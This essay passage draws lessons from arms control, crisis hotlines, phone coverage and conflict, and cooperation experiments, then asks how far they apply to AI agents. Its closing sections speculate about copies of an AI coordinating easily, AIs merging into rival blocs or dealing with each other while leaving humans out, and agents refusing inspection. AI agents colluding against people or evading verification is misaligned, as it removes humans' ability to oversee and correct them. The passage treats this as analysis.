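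Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States could still count Russian silos and submarines by satellite, but it reported that it could no longer certify Russia's compliance with the warhead limit. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but his offer did not restore inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

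Both sides still had the technical ability to verify the treaty, and its inspection methods had worked for nine years. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that understanding why adversaries negotiate at all must come before asking how to enforce an agreement.

### Faster messages between enemies

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had no quick, private way to reach each other. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a long letter offering to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The letter took about twelve hours to transmit and translate. The next morning, before President Kennedy had replied, Moscow radio broadcast a second message that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or lost control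 of his government.

The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled that he sent urgent coded telegrams by handing them to a messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms on 28 October, he had his reply read on the radio to save time.

In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line, which began operating that August. The "hotline" used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of translation errors. Its first important use came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake, and American aircraft took off to help it. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not take them for an attack.

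A fast message helps most when both sides want to avoid the same accident and the sender has no reason to lie. Speed does little to make a promise or denial credible if the other side already has reason to doubt it. In December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied sooner than he could have by ordinary means, but he gave the false explanation that the Afghan government had asked for help.

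Nobody can measure how many wars the hotline prevented, because leaders have used it rarely and there is no comparable pair of enemies without one. The telegraph already carried messages within hours in July 1914, but that was not enough to stop the crisis. A bargain both sides could accept ended the Cuban crisis, and it included a secret American promise to remove the missiles from Turkey.

The United States also had to check that the Soviet missiles had left Cuba. Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into the country, so the Soviet Union shipped the missiles home on open decks, and the crews pulled back the covers so that American ships and aircraft could photograph the missiles. The Americans could count the departing missiles without learning anything about Cuban defences.

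### Why phones brought violence in Africa and less of it in Iraq

Mobile phones help people coordinate whatever they want to do. In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) argue that this includes rebellion. Rebel groups have a coordination problem because every member would rather let the others take the risks. With phones, leaders can keep track of distant fighters, time attacks and spread news of government atrocities.

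Pierskalla and Hollenbach divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometres across. They compared phone coverage in 2007 with records of deadly organised violence in 2008 and found that violence was more likely in squares with coverage, after allowing for differences in population, income, terrain, past violence and distance from the capital. They found the same when they followed squares over three years, and when they used differences in how well countries regulated their phone markets to predict coverage. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, put the effect at 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year. Since 3.3 percent of squares had violence in 2008, this is a rise of very roughly 15 to 30 percent.

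Part of the increase may come from better reporting, since journalists are more likely to hear about a killing in a place with phones. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that their data include only fatal events, which are harder to miss. They also found a weaker effect far from capitals, where phones should have improved reporting the most. Shapiro and Weidmann doubt that reporting explains the whole result, but think the true effect is probably substantially smaller than the estimate.

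In Iraq, Shapiro and Weidmann found the opposite, using the locations of phone towers and records of attacks between 2004 and 2009. When a new tower gave an area its first coverage, violence there fell by about 40 percent of its average level. Towers that only added capacity where phones already worked had no such effect on attacks with home-made bombs. This comparison makes it less likely that the company was just building towers in places that were becoming safer anyway.

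Iraqi insurgents had expected phones to help them. They used phones to set off bombs, spared the network when they attacked water and electricity supplies, and threatened companies that were slow to build towers. But phones also let civilians report insurgents without being seen with a soldier. The occupation authorities set up a telephone tip line in 2003, with nearly $10 million to advertise it. American forces could also trace calls, which helped them find and kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq.

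Both results can be right if phones help rebels to organise everywhere but help governments only where they can use the information. Suppose rebels in an area carry out ten attacks a month, and phones would let them attempt twelve. A government that can act on tips and intercepted calls stops half of the twelve, leaving six, or 40 percent fewer than before phones. A government that can stop only one in twenty leaves an average of 11.4, or 14 percent more.

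Shapiro and Weidmann suggest this explanation themselves, noting that many African governments lack the means to exploit such information. Shapiro and Siegel report in *Coordination and security* that rebels in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks while those in Iraq wanted them kept running, so the balance of the two effects seems to vary, or at least rebels think it does. The explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it directly by comparing stronger and weaker governments with the same method. Bailard (2015), who looked at ethnic groups instead of squares on a map, found only mixed support for the proposed mechanisms linking phones to conflict.

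### When better monitoring helps

In the arms-control cases, monitoring best supported an agreement when other parties could detect a breach, could respond before it gave the violator a decisive advantage, and learned little else from the monitoring.

| What governments tried to limit | Could others see a breach? | Could they respond in time? | Did looking help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes, through spies and newspapers | Yes, ships took years to build | Very little |
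| Missile launchers, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Yes | Little, since the satellites flew anyway |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Rarely, and without proof | Doubtful | Inspections might have |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Yes, with inspectors | Yes | Little, once inspectors had the scanner |
| Iraqi weapons, 1991–2003 | Only with very intrusive inspections | Yes | Yes, a great deal |
| Deployed warheads, 2011–2026 | Yes, until inspections stopped | Yes | Russia claimed so from 2023 |

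A state that detects a breach in time to respond may still be unwilling to do so. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is reluctant to act on breaches because it wants to protect the process of arms control, and so keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The case of a Soviet radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk partly supports this. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, in a location the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow. The United States complained but stayed in the treaty. In 1989, however, the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar, which it had never finished.

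The slow response did little harm in that case because a radar takes years to build. A slow response would do more harm with warheads, which a country can add to existing missiles within months. Wolfsthal (2020) claims in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. That seems fair if the claim accounts for the competition that moved from launchers to warheads.

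A government may also keep quiet about a breach because publishing its proof would reveal how it found out. Commercial satellites make this less of a problem. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) describes how private organisations can now publish images that governments once controlled, and so check what governments claim. This makes a breach harder to ignore, but it also means a government can no longer settle a minor one in private.

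When inspections would reveal too much, Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether each side has complied. Both sides would have to trust it, just as AI agents would have to trust a mediator. The United Nations was supposed to play this role in Iraq, but the CIA used UN inspectors to spy.

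## How far the human record applies to AI agents

Some people extrapolate from human history and expect AI agents to face the same obstacles that kept Uganda's factions and the governments of 1914 from reaching agreement. Others think AI agents differ so much from people that the record hardly applies. They disagree mainly about why people failed to agree. More intelligent agents should do better if people failed because they reasoned badly, but intelligence may not help much if they failed because nobody could enforce an agreement.

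### Was intelligence what people lacked?

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested whether more intelligent groups cooperate more. The researchers gave university students a reasoning test and invited them back two days later to play repeated games for money. They put the higher scorers in some sessions and the lower scorers in others, without telling the students why.

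The main game was a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid 48 each for mutual cooperation, 25 each for mutual defection, 50 for defecting alone and 12 for cooperating alone. After every round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 4 × 48 = 192 each. A player who defected from the start against someone who then retaliated could expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

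The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, the rate rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 percent in the lower-scoring ones. Proto and colleagues trace much of the gap to lapses by lower scorers, who were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 points at once but lost them more later. Higher scorers kept to their strategy and punished defection at least as reliably as lower scorers did, which may have taught their partners to cooperate. In mixed sessions, lower scorers cooperated more than they did among themselves.

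Intelligence made much less difference in other games. In a stag hunt, where nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates, both groups soon cooperated and kept doing so. When the chance of another round in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 50 percent, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual session.

The payoffs help explain the effect of the shorter game. A player who opens with cooperation loses 13 if the partner always defects, however long the game lasts. If the partner would reciprocate, cooperating is worth 67 more than defecting in the longer game, but only 21 more in the shorter one. Cooperation therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance of meeting a reciprocator is above about 16 percent in the longer game, or 38 percent in the shorter one.

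Agreeableness increased cooperation less than intelligence did. When Proto and colleagues sorted students by personality instead, the more agreeable groups started with about 10 percentage points more cooperation, but most of this lead disappeared. More conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious.

All the participants were university students, so the experiment compared fairly able people with somewhat abler ones. They also didn't know their partners' scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell when players knew each other's scores, because the more intelligent players trusted weaker partners less. In a game where players disagreed slightly about which good outcome was best, the more intelligent ones tried to force their own choice.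 AI agents of different generations might have the same trouble, since they could often tell which was more capable.

### When nobody can enforce a deal with the powerful

Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, considers a failure that intelligence does not fix. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the legal rights. A political version would imply that rulers never keep harmful policies for long, since their subjects could pay them to change course. Acemoglu argues that this does not hold because no higher authority can enforce such a deal against those in power.

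Suppose a ruler's trade monopoly brings him 30 and leaves the citizens with 30. Without it, the economy would produce 100, and the citizens could pay the ruler 40 and keep 60. But if the ruler keeps his army, he can take more than 40 once the citizens have invested in new businesses, so they don't invest. If he gives up the army first, the citizens no longer need to pay him. The monopoly therefore stays, even though both sides can see the better outcome and work out why they won't reach it.

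A laboratory test, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports this explanation. Groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if only some players had them and even if using them meant redistributing political power.

The two sets of results are consistent. The students in Proto and colleagues' experiment could always retaliate in the next round, and no player could change the rules. Under those conditions, intelligence helped people find a good strategy and stick to it. Acemoglu's ruler, by contrast, can change the rules. The language models in CoopEval could presumably follow the reasoning in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and they mostly defected when the game had no added mechanism to support cooperation.

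So the argument from intelligence alone looks weak for the most dangerous conflicts, in which one side could become strong enough to ignore retaliation. But Acemoglu's argument doesn't bear on the claim that AI agents could bind themselves without an enforcer, because no ruler has ever been able to show his subjects the program that would decide his future actions.

### Each larger society coordinated more people

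One reader of Dai's 2019 post saw a long trend toward easier coordination. A whole band of hunter-gatherers will risk their lives to attack a tiger that has attacked a child, even though the child is already dead. Hunter-gatherers who raid a village may later face professional soldiers whom thousands of farmers have fed and equipped for years. European powers that often fought each other still divided most of Africa among themselves. The reader expected AIs to behave similarly, competing fiercely with each other but still making deals that leave humans out.

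The examples support the claim that outsiders can underestimate how well their rivals coordinate, but they are much weaker evidence that coordination brings peace. A participant in the same discussion pointed out in reply that each of these groups coordinated against outsiders without achieving peace among its own kind. This may be because larger societies also face harder problems. European governments met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and thirty years later most of them were at war with each other.

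Many larger societies formed when one ruler conquered others, and they kept the peace inside their borders with courts, police and soldiers. Their people didn't necessarily become better at trusting promises that nobody would enforce. To that extent, the growth of states supports the view that agreements need an enforcer. The trend toward larger societies also leaves out the many attempts at larger unions that broke up.

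Another reader of Dai's post assumed, without evidence to the contrary, that AI would continue existing trends, because most technologies have not disrupted the slow changes in how people resolve conflicts. That reader expected cooperation to become easier gradually. This is a reasonable starting point if the trend is clear.

### Has war declined?

The best-known case for a peaceful trend is Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that many kinds of violence have fallen and that war deaths have declined as a share of population. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* summarizes his explanation that states, commerce and contact with other cultures have strengthened empathy, self-control and reason. Pinker does not claim that the decline must continue, as Spagat stresses in a talk on the dispute.

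Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, object that the data cannot show such a decline. A few enormous wars account for a large share of all deaths, so an average over a period that happens to contain none of them will be misleadingly low. They studied 2,000 years of conflicts with methods designed for extreme events. Those methods need a scale without an upper limit, but no war can kill more people than exist, so they converted the death tolls to such a scale. They write that their results are "at variance with the prevailing claims" about a long peace.

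The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. Over five centuries, he counted about two wars per century that engulfed the international system, which implies about a 2 percent chance each year. At that rate, 70 years without such a war would happen by luck about a quarter of the time.

Braumoeller also examined smaller uses of force, such as missile strikes and border skirmishes, since any of them could start a war. The Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?* (2013) reports that he found essentially no change over 200 years after accounting for which countries were able to fight each other. Empires had broken up into smaller, weaker states that were farther apart, so fewer pairs of countries could go to war. He concluded that countries were no less willing to fight but had less opportunity.

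His later book, *Only the Dead* (2019), found that small wars are as likely as ever to become very large ones. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that a century with 50 wars has about a 13 percent chance of at least one that kills more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle, or roughly 1 in 360 for each war. But Braumoeller also found that countries started fewer conflicts after the Cold War. *Is War Less Deadly?* points out that his conclusion about how deadly wars are depends on their sizes following a particular mathematical pattern, a power law.

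Failing to detect a decline in the risk of war doesn't show that there was none. Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* gives a hypothetical example in which the average gap between wars with more than 10 million deaths rose from 100 years to 500 in 1945. If such wars come at random, the probability of going 80 years without one is about 85 percent with the longer gap and 45 percent with the shorter one. The absence of such a war since 1945 would therefore be less than twice as likely if the risk had fallen, and it would take almost 400 years without one to make the ratio 20 to 1. Reaching a conclusion sooner requires looking at the causes of wars as well as their frequency.

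Pinker's critics seem right that the peace since 1945 is weak evidence of a lasting change, but they haven't shown that the risk of war stayed the same. We can't tell from either side's evidence whether agents with better ways to make agreements would stop fighting.

### Larger groups can fight larger wars

Even if the share of people who die in war has really fallen, wars may not have become smaller. Oka, Kissel and colleagues argue in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties* that the same scaling laws apply to small societies and modern states. As a population grows, more people fight and die, but they make up a smaller share of it. For example, a country of 100 million that sends a million people to fight commits a much smaller share of its population than a village of 100 that sends 25, but its war is much larger.

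Combining groups has a similar effect. Sixteen independent states form 120 pairs that could go to war. If they join two alliances of eight, only one pair is left, but a war between the alliances would involve all sixteen. Braumoeller found something like this among international orders, which are groups of states that share rules and institutions. These orders mostly kept the peace among their members but made war between orders more likely, as in the rivalry between the Soviet bloc and the West.

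This matters for Dai's suggestion that AIs might keep merging until only two groups were left, with no trusted third party between them. Two groups would have far fewer disputes than thousands of separate agents, but any that led to fighting would be far more destructive. The human record gives no reason to assume that the last merger would be as easy as the earlier ones.

### Where AI agents differ from people

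**Inspectable code** is the difference with the fewest human precedents. Satellites could count Soviet silos but could not show what Soviet leaders would do with the missiles. In the civil wars Walter studied, rebels feared what the government would do after they disarmed. An agent that could prove how its program would act might have reassured them. To that extent, historical failures make the prospects for AI agents look worse than they are. But the Iraqi inspections suggest that agents may refuse to let an enemy inspect them, and neural networks are still hard to interpret.

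**Jointly designed successors.** People have also built joint successors, such as merged companies, national armies and federal governments, but the people in them had older loyalties. The American states created a federal government in 1789, and in 1861 eleven states tried to leave it and fought a war to do so. Two AIs could build a successor that had never belonged to either side, which would remove one common reason such unions fail. The transfer of power could still go wrong. Gradual disarmament doesn't protect Walter's rebels, and a gradual merger protects two AIs only if neither has a hidden reserve. The AIs therefore depend on verification more than the comparison with a company merger suggests.

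A general who plans a coup needs thousands of subordinates to obey, and each has reason to refuse if he expects the others to refuse. Copies of one AI model may not have to guess about each other in this way, and a developer can change all of them at once. That makes coordination among copies easier than in any human case on record. Copying also makes punishment less effective. A Maghribi agent who cheated risked his only reputation and his whole career, while an AI agent with a thousand copies may lose little when a victim shuts one down. Human evidence therefore probably overstates how well reputation could restrain AI agents, unless others can hold all the copies responsible for what one of them does.

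**Similarity between copies.** Two copies of a model in the same position will often reason alike. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section thinks there is a probability *q* that its partner will make the same choice as it does. Cooperating is then worth 2*q* on average and defecting is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*), so cooperating looks better if *q* is above 0.75. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's.

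Similarity between agents doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the simulated bank runs, copies of the same model usually let the bank fail when they had no way to commit. If copies cooperate well with each other, each developer's agents could end up like one of Braumoeller's international orders, peaceful among themselves but more dangerous to other developers' agents.

People usually have some shared norms and long-standing reputations to rely on. Proto and colleagues assumed that a typical student could spot the natural way to cooperate in their games and would expect a partner to spot it too. Ostrom's farmers and fishers had dealt with their neighbours for generations. Very different AIs may have no such shared norms, and a long record is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when its developer has just retrained it. Human successes are therefore a worse guide to AI agents than human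 failures. The difference between people and AIs is smaller for today's language models, which learn many of the same conventions from human writing.

The Russian army programme that frightened German leaders would have taken years to complete, but an AI might gain a comparable advantage within weeks by running more copies or finishing a new round of training. Faster shifts in power leave inspectors, courts and diplomats less time to respond.

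AI agents could also renegotiate faster, and Powell's logic implies that this can help. In the earlier example, two sides divided a total of 200 over two periods, and a war at any point cost each side 10. If A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3 between the periods, A can get at most 140 from peace, less than the 150 it expects from fighting at once. Suppose instead that the same total is split evenly over six shorter periods, and A's chance falls by 0.1 each time. B can then keep making concessions while A is still strong, and A can get up to about 157 from peace, so it no longer needs to fight. The benefit comes from limiting how far power shifts before the sides can next adjust their deal, so faster renegotiation would not help if a sudden breakthrough shifted power all at once.

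### What each position would need from history

Those who expect advanced agents to settle their disputes can't rely on the long peace or the growth of states. They would have to show that most human conflicts came from an inability to make binding promises, and that agreements followed when people gained some of that ability. The conflicts in Uganda and Chad fit the first claim, but Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia doesn't. The best evidence for the second claim is that satellites and a factory scanner made new arms treaties possible. But these tools only showed each side what the other was doing, and governments could still leave the treaties. They would therefore also need evidence from outside history that AI agents can bind themselves more tightly than governments can.

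History supports the view that the power to commit causes conflict only if some rivals fought because they had become better at binding themselves. The military timetables of 1914 are the obvious candidate, but Trachtenberg argues that leaders knowingly accepted the risk of war, which counts against this example. A fair test would compare similar rivals that differed in how firmly they could commit, and the cases so far don't allow that comparison. The human record may also understate the danger, because people can nearly always back out. The Tsar cancelled general mobilisation within hours of ordering it, which an automatic system might not have allowed.

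The case for outside enforcement has more direct evidence behind it, especially Walter's study of civil wars. Its supporters would have to show that outsiders helped because they could punish a breach. El Salvador's peace, which held without such a threat, counts against them. They would also have to show that AI agents couldn't do the enforcer's job themselves with readable programs or a joint successor, a technological question that can't be settled with evidence from civil wars. Even if they are right that powerful agents need an enforcer, the guarantors in Walter's study were foreign governments that already had armies, whereas someone would first have to build an enforcer for AI systems stronger than any government.
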